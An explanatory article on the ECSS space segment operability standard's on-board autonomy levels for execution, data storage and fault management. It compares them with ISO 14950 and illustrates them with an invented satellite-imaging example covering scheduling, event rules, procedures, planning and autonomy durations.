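# ECSS autonomy levels for spacecraft: execution, data storage and fault management

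## What is the ECSS operability standard, and what does it grade?

ECSS-E-ST-70-11, *Space segment operability*, is a European engineering standard for uncrewed spacecraft. It lists what a spacecraft must be able to do so that people on Earth can operate it, both in normal flight and in the emergencies its designers foresaw. One part grades on-board autonomy, meaning what the spacecraft can manage without those people. The current version, ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), has four levels for carrying out the mission (E1 to E4) and two for storing data (D1 and D2). The previous version, ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2008), also had two for handling faults (F1 and F2).

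### How people fly a spacecraft from the ground

The operators of an uncrewed spacecraft work in a control centre on Earth and communicate with the spacecraft through radio stations. The operators, the centre and the stations make up the ground (in the standard, the "ground segment"), and the flying part of the mission is the spacecraft (the "space segment"). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has its own operability standard, ISO 14950, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Space Systems — Unmanned Spacecraft Operability* (2024) reproduces unchanged. It lists four jobs for the operators: delivering the mission's products or services, doing routine housekeeping, recovering from problems on board, and managing resources so that the mission lasts.

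Operators send telecommands to the spacecraft and receive telemetry from it. A telecommand is an instruction, which can be as small as flipping one relay or as large as putting a whole instrument into a new mode. Telemetry is all the data the spacecraft generates, from readings on its own condition to scientific measurements. In the simplest way of working, an operator sends a telecommand, and the spacecraft checks it, rejects it if it is malformed, and otherwise carries it out. The telemetry shows the effect, and the operator then decides what to send next.

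That loop breaks whenever the link does. Some breaks are predictable. A spacecraft's orbit carries it in and out of a station's view, so contact is limited to separate periods called passes, and missions may have to share contact time. During solar conjunction, the Sun comes between the Earth and a distant spacecraft and can drown out the signal. Other breaks are unexpected, such as when the spacecraft loses its pointing, an onboard radio or ground station fails, or the signal becomes too weak. Even when the link is good, radio signals travelling at the speed of light take minutes to reach Earth from another planet, so operators see a situation that is already old, and their response takes minutes more to arrive.

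People are also too slow to respond to some faults. A short circuit in the power supply or a loss of attitude control (control over which way the spacecraft points) can quickly threaten a spacecraft. ISO 14950 therefore forbids designs that rely on the ground to respond to an anomaly faster than a limit set for each mission, typically one minute. In 2008 ECSS required designers to place on board any control function that must respond faster than the ground can. Under the 2025 text, a spacecraft must not need monitoring or commanding from the ground until it has separated from the launcher, and after that it must be able to survive alone for a set period. Every spacecraft therefore has some autonomy, and the levels describe how much.

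### ECSS, its requirements and tailoring

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) is a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national space agencies and European industry associations to write and maintain common standards. ECSS states its requirements as results to achieve, and each organisation can choose how to achieve them.

Verbs in an ECSS standard have fixed meanings: "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. ECSS warns that "may" and "can" have completely different meanings. A typical requirement is that the mission must survive any telecommand that runs at the wrong moment or while the spacecraft is wrongly configured for it. A note beneath it gives one way to comply, which is to split a dangerous action into two independent telecommands, one to arm and one to fire, so that neither does harm alone.

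Each mission tailors the standard before its requirements bind the project. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2005) defined tailoring as evaluating individual requirements and applying them to a specific project, by selecting among them and, in exceptional cases, modifying them or adding new ones. Under the 2025 text, each mission needs to select the requirements that apply and add its own. At the same stage, the project must either change each recommendation's "should" to "shall" or delete the recommendation.

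Some requirements also include named quantities, called mission constants, whose values ECSS leaves each mission to set. For example, the spacecraft must confirm the execution of a telecommand within a certain delay, but a delay that suits a satellite near the Earth may not suit a probe in deep space.

The 2005 and 2008 issues helped projects tailor the standard with an annex that listed every requirement and the potential impact of leaving it out. ECSS put a draft revision, *Space segment operability* (2024), out for public review from 8 July to 20 September 2024, with a cover note that the table would be updated after the review. ECSS instead removed the table from the final text, as the change log shows, so project teams tailoring the current standard must work out the impact of leaving out a requirement themselves.

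### What "operability" and "autonomy" mean

The ECSS standard defines operability as the capability of a spacecraft to be operated by the ground throughout its mission. Operation should make the best use of resources and maximize the quality, quantity and availability of the mission's products, and it must not compromise the spacecraft's safety. The standard divides operability into six categories, including observability (the ground can see the spacecraft's state) and commandability (the ground has the controls it needs to change that state). ISO 14950 suggests ways to measure operability, such as the number of operators a spacecraft needs, how qualified they must be, and how quickly the mission resumes after a fault. By these measures, a spacecraft that performs well can still be hard to operate if it needs a large team of specialists.

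ECSS defines on-board autonomy more narrowly, as the "capability of the space segment to manage nominal or contingency operations" without ground intervention for a given period. "Nominal" means normal, and a contingency is a situation in which something has gone wrong. ECSS has kept the definition's wording through all three issues of the standard.

The definition is broader than everyday usage because it doesn't require the spacecraft to choose anything. A satellite that spends a week working through a list of telecommands written on Earth counts as autonomous for that week, since it is managing nominal operations without intervention. The definition is also stricter, because it includes a duration. ISO 14950 defines autonomy without one, as the extent to which a spacecraft can handle operations without the ground, and only adds later that a spacecraft will generally need its autonomy for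 a defined minimum time and not indefinitely.

### The eight levels

The 2008 issue sorted on-board autonomy into three scales, with eight levels between them.

| Level | Subject | What the spacecraft can do | In the 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Normal operations | Follow real-time control from the ground, with stored telecommands only for safety | Present |
| E2 | Normal operations | Carry out a plan that the ground wrote and loaded in advance | Present |
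| E3 | Normal operations | Adapt its operations to events, and run control procedures stored on board | Present |
| E4 | Normal operations | Re-plan the mission to meet goals | Present |
| D1 | Data storage | Keep essential data, such as event reports, after a ground outage or a failure | Present |
| D2 | Data storage | Keep all mission data, and so not depend on the ground being available | Present |
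| F1 | Faults | Report a fault, isolate the failed equipment and reach a safe state | Absent |
| F2 | Faults | Do all of F1, then return to normal operations and resume the mission's output | Absent |

A spacecraft can be graded separately on each scale. One at E2, D2 and F1 would follow a loaded plan, store all its data until the next pass, and wait in a safe state for help after a serious failure. D2 explicitly includes D1, and F2 includes F1. The entries for E1 to E4 have no such wording, but they are clearly ordered from more ground control to less.

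The tables grade capability by listing the functions that exist on board, without setting a standard for how well they work. For example, the whole "functions" entry for E4 is "Goal-oriented mission re-planning", which would cover a crude planner as well as a very good one.

The levels kept in the 2025 version changed little. In 2008 all three tables had the caption "Mission execution autonomy levels", apparently by oversight, and the data table now has its own. At E1 and E2, ECSS replaced "time-tagged" and "time-based" commands with "deferred" ones, which it defines as stored commands that wait for a set time or position. The wording of E2 now also covers a telecommand that waits for the spacecraft to reach a certain point in its orbit.

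### From ISO 14950 to the 2025 revision

ISO's draft standard *Space systems — Unmanned spacecraft operability* (2002) defined five levels for routine operations (R1 to R5) and three for contingencies (C1 to C3). ISO's member bodies voted on the draft between 3 January and 3 June 2002. Based on the wording of the two standards, these levels roughly match the later ECSS levels.

| ISO level | What it describes | Closest ECSS level |
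|---|---|---|
| R1 | Every on-board reconfiguration needs real-time commanding | E1 |
| R2 | Pre-programmed commands handle all predictable, time-dependent operations for a limited period | E2 |
| R3 | The spacecraft stores mission products without loss | D2 |
| R4 | Events drive on-board control, for example of power or navigation | E3 |
| R5 | The spacecraft plans its operations to maximise the mission's output | E4 |
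| C1 | A dangerous failure triggers survival mode, with no automatic attempt to continue the mission's output | F1 |
| C2 | Vital functions switch to backup equipment so that output can continue; the ground analyses the problem and switches back | F2, in part |
| C3 | Fault management is fully autonomous | F2 |

R3 describes how much data the spacecraft can store, whereas R2 and R4 describe what determines its next action, which is the clock at R2 and events at R4. If R1 to R5 form a cumulative scale, a spacecraft with event-driven control but too little memory for all its data has no proper level, because it meets R4 but not R3. A spacecraft with a large memory that only follows a timetable fits well enough at R3, but its higher grade reflects only its storage.

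By 2005 ECSS had taken storage out of the routine scale. The first European issue, dated 5 August 2005, already had all eight levels in the table above, including four for execution and two for data. The split also made room for a distinction that ISO's scale lacked, between keeping only the essential records (D1) and keeping everything (D2). The ISO and ECSS standards are still clearly related. ISO's draft and the 2008 ECSS issue both use a bolometer (a heat detector) in an infrared attitude sensor to illustrate the same requirement, on setting up equipment before it is switched on or put to use.

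ISO kept its original levels, R1 to R5 and C1 to C3, in the published standard, *Space systems — Unmanned spacecraft operability* (ISO 14950, 2004), and the Indian edition of 2024 reprints both tables. ISO last confirmed the standard in 2018 and may now merge it into a larger one. *Space systems — Mission definition and execution of space activities* (2026), an ISO draft dated 17 December 2025 and addressed to spacecraft owners, includes all of ISO 14950 as an annex, with both tables, and would replace the separate standard. The ISO and European scales are therefore both in use, and the same number can mean different things. Level 3 is storage in ISO's routine scale and event-based operation in the European one.

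ECSS published the next issue on 31 July 2008. It described the changes as editorial, and the eight levels did not change. The same text became a European standard, EN 16603-70-11, in 2015. ECSS published a revision of the 2008 issue on 15 October 2025. According to the change log, the working group wanted to add experience from modern operations, meet the needs of future missions, and remove overlap with a companion standard on the format of telecommands and telemetry.

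### Whether a mission must declare a level

ISO tags some of its detailed requirements with a level, such as C3, and these apply only to spacecraft at that level. In 2008, ECSS similarly limited its requirements on failure recovery to spacecraft at level F2.

The E and D levels, by contrast, are descriptive. ECSS introduces both scales by saying that levels "can be identified", and its own rules treat "can" as a descriptive word. Neither clause contains a "shall". After each table, the standard refers to the requirements for the functions concerned, such as on-board schedules, control procedures and storage. Those requirements apply if the spacecraft has the function, so a team that builds an on-board schedule has to meet the rules for schedules even if the project never specifies level "E2".

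The standard's binding text on autonomy comes just before the tables and does not mention levels. It requires designers to account for how long an interruption the mission can accept, how much ground station coverage to expect, and how long the ground might be unexpectedly unavailable. A project can meet all of these requirements without assigning itself a level on either scale.

ISO 14950 comes somewhat closer to requiring a declared autonomy level. It calls for a mission's operations plan to include a level of autonomy, and the published version requires the spacecraft's buyer or supplier to issue a matrix marking each requirement as applicable or not, with reasons for every exclusion. The matrix records which requirements apply, but not an autonomy level. A customer can write "E3" into a contract, and another ECSS document could demand a declared level, but the ECSS operability standard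 itself does not require one.

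## What does a spacecraft decide for itself at each execution level?

The four execution levels differ in how much people on the ground have settled before the spacecraft acts. An invented task shows how. A satellite in low Earth orbit carries a camera and a radar, and scientists want a picture of a volcano's crater. The satellite will pass over the volcano tomorrow at 10:14. Cloud may cover the crater at that moment, and the forecast isn't good enough to tell. Radar works through cloud, but it uses more power and the scientists find its images less useful. (All the figures for this satellite are made up.)

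### E1: operators send each command when they want it

At E1, operators control normal operations in real time. As the satellite approaches the volcano, they send four telecommands: turn towards the crater, switch on the camera, take the picture, and switch the camera off. The satellite carries out each telecommand when it arrives, so the operators decide both what it does and when.

ECSS requires that a single telecommand be enough to put an instrument into any of its predefined modes. The on-board software carries out the steps in between, such as configuring sensors. An E1 satellite's software may therefore be complicated, but an operator still has to start it.

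Operators also need to know that one step has finished before they send the next. ECSS requires that a telecommand's maximum execution time stay the same throughout the mission. The spacecraft must also notify the ground whenever it rejects or fails to carry out a ground telecommand.

E1 allows stored telecommands for safety, but ECSS gives no example of them. One plausible use is that before operators switch a camera on at 10:13, they load a command that will switch it off at 10:20. If the link drops in between, the camera still switches off instead of draining the battery.

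If the operators learn from a weather satellite at 10:10 that cloud has moved in, they can drop the photograph and use the radar instead. E1 works well for unexpected events while the link is up, because the operators can respond to anything they learn from telemetry or other sources. But if no ground station is in contact with the satellite as it passes over the volcano, nobody can take the picture.

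### E2: the spacecraft carries out a stored plan

At E2, the ground writes the plan in advance and loads it into the on-board schedule. The plan for the volcano has four entries.

| Release time | Telecommand |
|---|---|
| 10:09 | Turn towards the crater |
| 10:13 | Switch on the camera |
| 10:14 | Take the picture |
| 10:15 | Switch off the camera |

The satellite releases each telecommand when its clock reaches the release time, so it can take the picture while out of contact with any ground station. The ground still chose each action and when it would happen. ECSS reflects this by requiring each telecommand to carry the identity of its source, which is the ground for telecommands from the on-board schedule.

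The mechanics are in a companion standard, ECSS-E-ST-70-41, *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (2016). It describes on-board functions as numbered services, and each mission picks the ones it needs. ECSS's *Space engineering* list still has the 2016 issue, although ECSS put a draft revision out for review between December 2024 and February 2025.

Service 11, time-based scheduling, holds telecommands and their release times. When the ground tries to add an entry, the satellite rejects it if the schedule is full, if the release time is in the past or too close to the present, or if the telecommand fails the mission's checks. The satellite still accepts the valid entries sent with a rejected one, so one mistake doesn't lose a whole day's plan, but it can leave the plan incomplete. If the satellite accepts the first three entries above and rejects the fourth, the camera will turn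 on and stay on. The satellite reports the rejection, and operators have to repair the plan before it runs.

Service 22, position-based scheduling, releases commands according to the satellite's position in its orbit instead of the time. ECSS specifies the position as an orbit number and an angle around the orbit, measured from the equator. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.5 kilometres per second, so if it runs ten seconds ahead of the prediction, a picture scheduled by time will be centred about 75 kilometres too far along the track. Scheduling by position avoids this error, which makes it useful for targets on the ground. Service 22 can optionally keep a command after releasing it and repeat it after a set number of orbits.

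Both services can also sort entries into sub-schedules and groups. A sub-schedule holds the entries for one operation, such as the volcano photograph. A group usually covers a piece of equipment, such as the camera. The ground can then stop all the camera's entries with one telecommand and leave the rest of the plan running. Another optional function moves entries earlier or later by a fixed amount. If the shift would put any entry too close to the present, the satellite moves none of them.

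ECSS requires the schedule to be large enough for the whole autonomy period, which is the time the spacecraft must be able to operate without contact. For example, a satellite that makes 15 orbits a day and takes four pictures per orbit, with four telecommands per picture, needs room for 720 telecommands to cover a three-day period. ECSS also requires the use of resources such as power and memory to be predictable for each configuration of the spacecraft, so planners on the ground can calculate how much a plan will use before they load it.

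#### Commands that lapse

The ground can switch off the release of telecommands from the schedule and later switch it on again. Suppose release is off from 10:08 to 10:30, and the release times of all four telecommands pass in that period. ECSS requires that the satellite not release them when the ground switches release back on.

A scheduled telecommand is only right for a particular time and spacecraft state. By 10:30 the satellite is about 7,000 kilometres past the volcano. If it released all four telecommands at once, it would start a turn meant for a different place and switch on the camera before finishing the turn. At best it would photograph the sea, and at worst it would point the camera at the Sun.

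The ECSS packet standard prevents this by having the satellite delete each entry at its release time, whether or not it releases the telecommand. This rule stops commands from being released late, but it can also leave a sequence half finished. If the ground switches the schedule off at 10:14:30, for example, the camera is already on, and the satellite will delete the command that should have switched it off.

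ECSS prescribes no message to the ground when the satellite deletes a telecommand without releasing it. Operators can't tell from the number of entries left in the schedule either, because it falls by one whether or not the telecommand was released. They have to work out what happened from other telemetry, such as whether the schedule was on, and from the absence of the report that normally follows a telecommand's execution.

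#### When the plan no longer fits

Some changes don't disrupt a stored plan. For example, if the main camera electronics fail and the satellite switches to the backup set, the plan's entries still work, because ECSS requires telecommands to reach whichever unit is in use.

Failures within the sequence are harder to handle because, under the packet standard, the spacecraft releases each telecommand whether or not earlier ones succeeded. If the turn at 10:09 fails, the camera still comes on and takes photographs in the wrong direction. In 2008, ECSS required an interlock, which let one telecommand hold back later ones in the same sub-schedule. The 2025 scheduling requirements no longer include it, so a project that wants this protection has to specify it separately or build it from E3's event-based functions.

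The schedule doesn't depend on the weather, so the satellite carries out the same plan whether the sky is clear or cloudy. If cloud covers the target, the satellite still turns, photographs the cloud, and stores a useless picture. The operators find out after the next pass, when the picture has already used power and memory.

### E3: events trigger responses that the ground wrote

At E3, onboard events can change what the spacecraft does next. In the volcano task, a measurement starts a chain of event-based operations and control procedures.

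Suppose the satellite has a forward-looking sensor, and its software estimates once a second how much of the view ahead is cloud. This estimate is a parameter, an on-board value that telemetry can report. Service 12, on-board monitoring, can check a parameter in three ways.

- A limit check passes if the value lies between a low and a high limit.
- An expected-value check passes if the value, or a chosen part of it, equals a set value. This suits a status such as "on" or "off".
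- A delta check passes if the change from one reading to the next lies between two thresholds. It can catch a temperature that is still within limits but rising too fast.

In the 2008 operability standard, ECSS required all three. The packet standard of 2016 makes the delta check optional.

For cloud, the ground sets a limit check with a high limit of 60%. It also sets a repetition number, the number of checks in a row that must agree before the result counts. With a repetition number of three, the readings might be as follows.

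| Second | Cloud ahead | Check | Established result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | Within limits | None yet |
| 2 | 71% | Above high limit | None yet |
| 3 | 55% | Within limits | None yet |
| 4 | 74% | Above high limit | None yet |
| 5 | 79% | Above high limit | None yet |
| 6 | 83% | Above high limit | Above high limit: event |

The single high reading in second 2 has no effect. After three high readings in a row, the satellite raises an event, which Service 5 (event reporting) reports.

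The event-action service (Service 19) then looks for a rule that matches the report. Each rule pairs one event with one telecommand, which the satellite releases immediately. The rule stays active and applies again the next time the event occurs.

The satellite raises an event only when the established result of the check changes. If cloud stretches without a break from this volcano to another target, the result stays at "above high limit", so the satellite raises no event for the second target and the rule "if it's cloudy, use the radar" fails there. The ground can avoid this with an optional validity condition, for example by making the check count only while the satellite is approaching a target. The result then becomes "invalid" between targets, and cloud at the second one produces a new event.

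#### From one telecommand to a procedure

Because an event-action rule holds only one telecommand, a longer response has to go somewhere else. The telecommand can start a control procedure, which Service 18 manages. The ground can send the procedure's code in a telecommand, or have the satellite load it from a file already on board. A procedure for the volcano might have these steps:

1. Stop the volcano photograph's sub-schedule, so that the camera commands lapse.
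2. Read the battery charge.
3. If the charge is above 70%, switch on the radar, take an image of the crater and switch the radar off.
4. If the charge is 70% or lower, do nothing more until the next target.

ECSS requires procedures to have access to any engineering telemetry parameter available to the ground. The spacecraft must also be able to run several procedures at once and give some priority over others. A separate ECSS standard from 2010 covers control procedures.

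A procedure can send a command, check whether it worked, and choose the next step, much as an operator does at E1. It can do this because ECSS directs the execution reports for its telecommands to the on-board software that hosts the procedures. When a telecommand comes from the schedule or from an event-action rule, the report goes to the telecommand's original source, which here is the ground, so a schedule can't respond to its results in the same way.

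The operators still determined everything the satellite could do by choosing the 60% limit, the rule, the 70% threshold and both branches of the procedure. They did not fix which branch it would take or when. At 10:14 the satellite might be using the camera, using the radar or doing nothing, and the operators won't know which until they see the telemetry.

#### What can go wrong with rules

The rule's most obvious weakness is that it can fail in situations its author didn't foresee. If the volcano erupts that morning, the ash plume may look like cloud to the sensor, and the satellite will then cancel its photograph of the eruption, which is what the scientists most want to see. An operator at E1 would have noticed, and a satellite following a fixed plan at E2 would have taken the picture anyway.

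Rules can also conflict with the plan or with each other. If the procedure above left out its first step, the schedule would switch the camera on while the procedure was preparing the radar. The 2008 version of the ECSS standard required the spacecraft to avoid or recover from conflicts between autonomous actions and scheduled telecommands. The 2025 version also covers conflicts between autonomous actions, which become more likely as the number of rules grows.

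Even a rule that works as intended can cause problems later in the plan. The radar uses more power than the camera, and a photograph scheduled for half an hour later may need that power. Operators on the ground can add another check for this case and for others, but they have to think of each one in advance.

### Can an event start a procedure that the ground is supposed to control?

ECSS defines an on-board operations procedure as one that is stored on board and "whose activation is under ground segment control". Taken strictly, this definition excludes the procedure in the example, which started because a reading crossed a limit, possibly while the satellite was out of contact.

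Other parts of the same standards allow it. In a note on event-action, ECSS says that an event can trigger, for example, a telecommand that starts an operations procedure. In the packet standard, ECSS lists starting a control procedure as a typical action and mentions procedures that start other procedures.

The two can be reconciled by reading "control" more loosely. The ground loaded the procedure and wrote the rule that starts it, so it controls the conditions for activation even though it doesn't pick the moment. This reading fits how ECSS assigns responsibility. ECSS attributes a telecommand released by an event-action rule to whoever added the rule, so formally the ground started the procedure.

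The looser reading is probably the intended one, since E3 would otherwise lose much of its purpose. The definition may also be out of date. In 2008, ECSS called these programs "operations procedures" throughout their section of the requirements. The 2025 version mostly calls them "control procedures" there but keeps the definition under the old name. Still, the looser reading stretches the meaning of "control", because someone who wrote a rule three weeks earlier had to guess the situation that an operator starting a procedure would know. A project that copies the definition into a contract would be wise to add that events may start procedures, so that customer and supplier don't read it differently.

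### E4: the spacecraft plans its own actions to meet goals

At E4, the ground can request a result, such as the best available image of the crater this week, without specifying the actions. Software on board works out how and when to get it. ECSS gives very little detail about this level beyond the short table entry on re-planning.

After the table, ECSS refers to detailed requirements for the functions of E2 and E3, but not for E4. It gave no reference for E4 in 2008 either. None of the 20 services in the packet standard is for planning, although ECSS lets a mission define its own services.

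A planner still falls under the general requirements. For example, ECSS requires telemetry to include the actions that autonomous functions take, and its rule on conflicts applies to planners as well as procedures. A note also allows a telecommand to start an automated process with a specified goal, provided that the process has a bounded duration and the ground can monitor it. But the operability standard doesn't set requirements for how long the planner may take or what it should do if it finds no workable plan, so each project has to write its own.

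#### What a planner needs

A planner needs goals and a way to rank them when it can't meet them all. It also needs a model of the spacecraft that predicts what each activity will achieve and what resources it will use, along with constraints such as how long a turn takes or which instruments can't run together. It needs the spacecraft's current state and resource limits too, because a plan that was possible earlier may no longer be possible.

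Suppose the satellite has 55 watt-hours of energy and 16 gigabytes of memory to use before its next contact with the ground. It can choose from four activities, and the ground has given each a value. The planner can count only one image of the volcano, so taking both a photograph and a radar image adds no value over taking one.

| Activity | Value | Energy (Wh) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph the volcano | 10 if clear, 0 if cloudy | 20 | 8 |
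| Take a radar image of the volcano | 7 | 35 | 6 |
| Photograph a coast | 5 | 25 | 6 |
| Photograph a forest | 3 | 10 | 4 |

The planner looks for the combination with the highest total value that stays within both limits. These are the main candidates.

| Combination | Energy (Wh) | Memory (GB) | Value if clear | Value if cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano photograph, coast, forest | 55 | 18 (too much) | Not possible | Not possible |
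| Volcano photograph, coast | 45 | 14 | 15 | 5 |
| Volcano photograph, forest | 30 | 12 | 13 | 3 |
| Volcano radar, coast | 60 (too much) | 12 | Not possible | Not possible |
| Volcano radar, forest | 45 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Coast, forest | 35 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

When the forecast is for clear sky, the best plan is to photograph the volcano and the coast, for a value of 15. There isn't enough memory to include the forest. Then the sensor detects cloud, which reduces the plan's value to 5. The planner runs again and chooses the radar image and the forest, for a value of 10. It replaces the coast with the forest because energy is now the tighter limit.

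The E3 rule would have replaced the photograph with a radar image and left the rest of the plan alone. The radar image and the coast together need 60 watt-hours, 5 more than the satellite can use. Ground controllers could write a procedure that also swaps the coast for the forest. Four activities give only 16 combinations, including the one where the satellite does nothing, but 20 activities give more than a million, far too many to write a response for each.

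The line between E3 and E4 isn't always this clear, though. The ground could load a control procedure, as at E3, that contains a short search through a list of targets ranked by value. The procedure would then also be choosing actions to meet goals, as at E4. ECSS gives no test for deciding which level it belongs to.

#### Where errors come from at E4

When a planner chooses the actions, operators can't get an action wrong directly, but they can still set the wrong values. If they had given the coast a value of 8 instead of 5, the plan for a clear sky would be the same. Under cloud, however, the coast and the forest together would be worth 11, and the planner would drop the volcano, which might surprise the people who chose the value.

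The model can also be wrong. If the radar has aged and now uses 48 watt-hours instead of 35, the new plan will need 58 watt-hours, which is over the limit. The planner could not detect the error until the battery reading fell faster than predicted. The requirement for predictable resource use therefore matters more at E4 than at E2, where people on the ground can at least review the plan first.

Some of the standard's terms also fit E4 poorly. After choosing the radar and the forest, the planner would naturally replace the old entries in the on-board schedule with new ones. But ECSS defines the schedule as a facility for telecommands "loaded in advance from the ground" and names the ground as the source of everything released from it, which would be false for the planner's own entries. The packet standard handles this case better because it treats the source of a scheduled telecommand as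 whoever asked for it to be added. An on-board planner could be that source, and telemetry could then show which entries came from people and which from software.

### Where a decision is made and how powerful the command is

The levels describe where decisions are made, but they mostly don't specify which commands those decisions can lead to, so the scale does not measure how much a spacecraft may do on its own.

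| Level | What determines the action | What determines the moment | Which commands are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | An operator | An operator | Any that the ground can send |
| E2 | A plan from the ground | The clock or orbital position | Any telecommand |
| E3 | Rules and procedures from the ground, with on-board data selecting between them | An event or a step in a procedure | Any that the ground can send |
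| E4 | An on-board planner, working from the ground's goals | The planner | Not specified |

The last column barely changes from E1 to E3. ECSS requires that the ground be able to load any telecommand into the schedule, and that event-action rules and control procedures be able to issue any command the ground can send. An E3 rule can therefore command a photograph or a thruster firing.

This includes the most dangerous commands. ECSS requires separate arming and firing steps for them, which protect against a single stray telecommand but offer little protection against a faulty procedure that sends both. ECSS also suggests the on-board schedule or a procedure as an alternative way to carry out a critical command that normally comes from the ground.

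Under the ECSS packet standard, each mission lists the on-board processes that the schedule, the event-action rules and the procedures can each command. If a mission left the propulsion software off the event-action list, those rules could not command the thrusters directly. But ECSS assumes that every command of a listed process is available, so the list cannot block individual commands. Leaving a process off the list would also conflict with the operability standard's requirement that rules can reach any command, and the project would have to tailor that requirement. ECSS states that the packet standard includes no protection against "inadequate operations" and leaves that protection to each mission.

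A higher execution level can carry less risk than a lower one. For example, an E2 satellite may have an engine burn scheduled for 03:00, when it is out of contact. If the ground made an error in the burn, the satellite could end up in the wrong orbit before anyone can respond. An E4 satellite whose planner can only choose between camera targets may waste a day's pictures, but it can't change its orbit. To judge what a spacecraft could do without the ground, a project needs to know its execution level and which commands each on-board function can issue.

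## How long must a spacecraft manage alone, and what must it store?

An execution level describes what a spacecraft can do without the ground, but not for how long. One E2 spacecraft may carry a schedule for a weekend and another a schedule for a month. ECSS leaves each mission to set the duration through mission constants. Four of these constants matter most here.

| Constant (2025) | Unit | What it sets |
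|---|---|---|
| NOM_OPS_PER | Days | The minimum time for which the spacecraft can continue normal operations without contact |
| SAFE_TIME | Days | The minimum time for which it can survive in safe mode without contact |
| GRD_RSP_TIME_NOM | Hours | The shortest reaction time that a design may demand of the ground in non-critical phases |
| GRD_RSP_TIME_CRIT | Hours | The same, in critical phases |

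Safe mode is a configuration that keeps the spacecraft safe and in contact until the ground recovers it. SAFE_TIME applies after a failure that the spacecraft can't recover from by itself. If it can switch to a backup unit and carry on, NOM_OPS_PER applies instead.

For most missions, a NOM_OPS_PER of ten days also rules out execution level E1, though ECSS doesn't draw this connection. An E1 spacecraft depends on real-time control for its normal operations, so it can't continue them for ten days without contact unless they need no commands, as with a satellite that only relays signals.

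A larger value for either response time means more autonomy, though it is easy to assume the opposite. If a mission sets GRD_RSP_TIME_NOM to 12 hours, the spacecraft must never need an answer from operators in less than 12 hours, whether operations are normal or something has gone wrong. Operators can still respond sooner, but the control centre could leave the spacecraft unattended overnight. In its 2008 tailoring guide, ECSS warned that dropping the equivalent requirement could require a special ground set-up and extra staff.

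A mission may accept a shorter reaction time in a critical phase, such as arrival at a planet, when a full team is on duty. ECSS also uses GRD_RSP_TIME_CRIT for the period after separation from the launcher, when the spacecraft must survive without ground support.

Another constant, NO_TC_TIMEOUT, can interfere with these four. It sets how long the spacecraft waits without receiving a telecommand before it starts a recovery, for example by reconfiguring its radio. If the timeout is 7 days and a planned silence lasts 20, the spacecraft will start an unnecessary recovery on day 7. Operators can prevent this by lengthening the timeout from the ground before the silence begins.

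### What changed from the 2008 durations

In 2008, ECSS had three separate durations, for execution, data and failure, and two response times for the ground.

| 2008 constant | What it set | Closest 2025 constant |
|---|---|---|
| AUT_DUR_EXEC | How long the spacecraft can carry out normal operations alone | NOM_OPS_PER |
| AUT_DUR_DATA | How long it can store mission data | NOM_OPS_PER, in part |
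| AUT_DUR_FAIL | How long it stays safe after a single failure | SAFE_TIME |
| ANOM_RESP_TIME | The minimum time for the ground to react to an anomaly | GRD_RSP_TIME_NOM and GRD_RSP_TIME_CRIT |
| GRND_RESP_TIME | The response time for control functions that involve the ground | GRD_RSP_TIME_NOM and GRD_RSP_TIME_CRIT |

A mission could therefore ask for 30 days of operations but only 7 days of data storage. ISO uses one constant, AUT_DUR, for both routine operations and contingencies, but a mission may give it a different value for each. A separate constant, MIN_SURV_DUR, sets the minimum time the spacecraft must survive without the ground after a failure puts it into survival mode.

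ECSS also redefined the period after a failure. AUT_DUR_FAIL included the time the ground needed for diagnosis and full recovery. If that work took 3 days, a 10-day value allowed only 7 days without contact. SAFE_TIME now counts only the time during which the spacecraft needs no contact, so a 10-day value allows the full 10 days. The new requirement also covers failures in several unrelated functions, rather than just a single failure.

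### Solar conjunction and the deep-space values

For deep-space missions, ECSS gives a typical NOM_OPS_PER of 10 days plus the longest solar conjunction, if any. It recommends a SAFE_TIME at least that long. Both figures are in notes, so they are guidance, not requirements.

During conjunction, the spacecraft is on the far side of the Sun from Earth. Its signals pass through the hot, electrically charged gas around the Sun, which distorts them, and an antenna on Earth pointed at the spacecraft also picks up radio noise from the Sun. This interference starts before the Sun blocks the signal path. Operators usually stop sending telecommands while the interference is worst, because a corrupted telecommand could do more harm than no telecommand.

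The speed at which Mars appears to pass the Sun gives a rough estimate of how long a spacecraft there must manage alone near conjunction. The Earth overtakes Mars about every 780 days, so the angle between the two planets, measured at the Sun, changes by 360/780, or about 0.46 degrees a day. Mars is about 1.52 Earth–Sun distances from the Sun and, near conjunction, 2.52 from the Earth. Mars therefore appears from Earth to move past the Sun at about 0.46 × 1.52/2.52, or 0.28 degrees a day.

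If the link is unusable within 2 degrees of the Sun on either side, Mars takes about 14 days to cross those 4 degrees. With a 3-degree limit, it takes about 21 days. These estimates assume circular orbits and a path straight behind the Sun. Real conjunctions vary, so the guidance uses the longest one the mission will meet.

Suppose the mission plan for a Mars orbiter allows 20 days for conjunction. The orbiter's NOM_OPS_PER would typically be 30 days, and its SAFE_TIME should be at least 30 days. If a serious failure occurs on the first day, the orbiter has to wait in safe mode for nearly all 20 days. ECSS doesn't explain the extra ten days, but they would allow for a station failure or missed passes just after conjunction.

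Everything else the orbiter depends on has to last as long. ECSS notes that the ground typically uploads data for pointing the spacecraft and its antennas at intervals, so operators would have to load enough for the whole period before conjunction. Telemetry counters must not pass their maximum and restart from zero while the ground is unavailable. A 16-bit counter that advances once a second would restart after about 18 hours, and operators who regained contact after 20 days couldn't tell how many times it had restarted.

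### What a spacecraft stores at D1 and D2

A spacecraft that works out of contact must also store data. At D1 it stores essential data, such as event reports, and at D2 it stores all mission data, both science data and readings on its own condition.

An event report records something that happened on board, such as a change of mode, a failed telecommand or a switch to backup equipment. After an outage, live telemetry shows only the spacecraft's present state. It might show that the backup radio is on, but not that the main radio overheated nine days earlier and that the spacecraft tried twice to restart it. Operators need that history before they decide whether to switch back to the main radio.

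Event reports matter even more at the higher execution levels, E3 and E4. Operators already have the plan that an E2 spacecraft is supposed to follow, but they don't know in advance which actions an E3 or E4 spacecraft will take. Without stored reports, they may be unable to reconstruct what it did.

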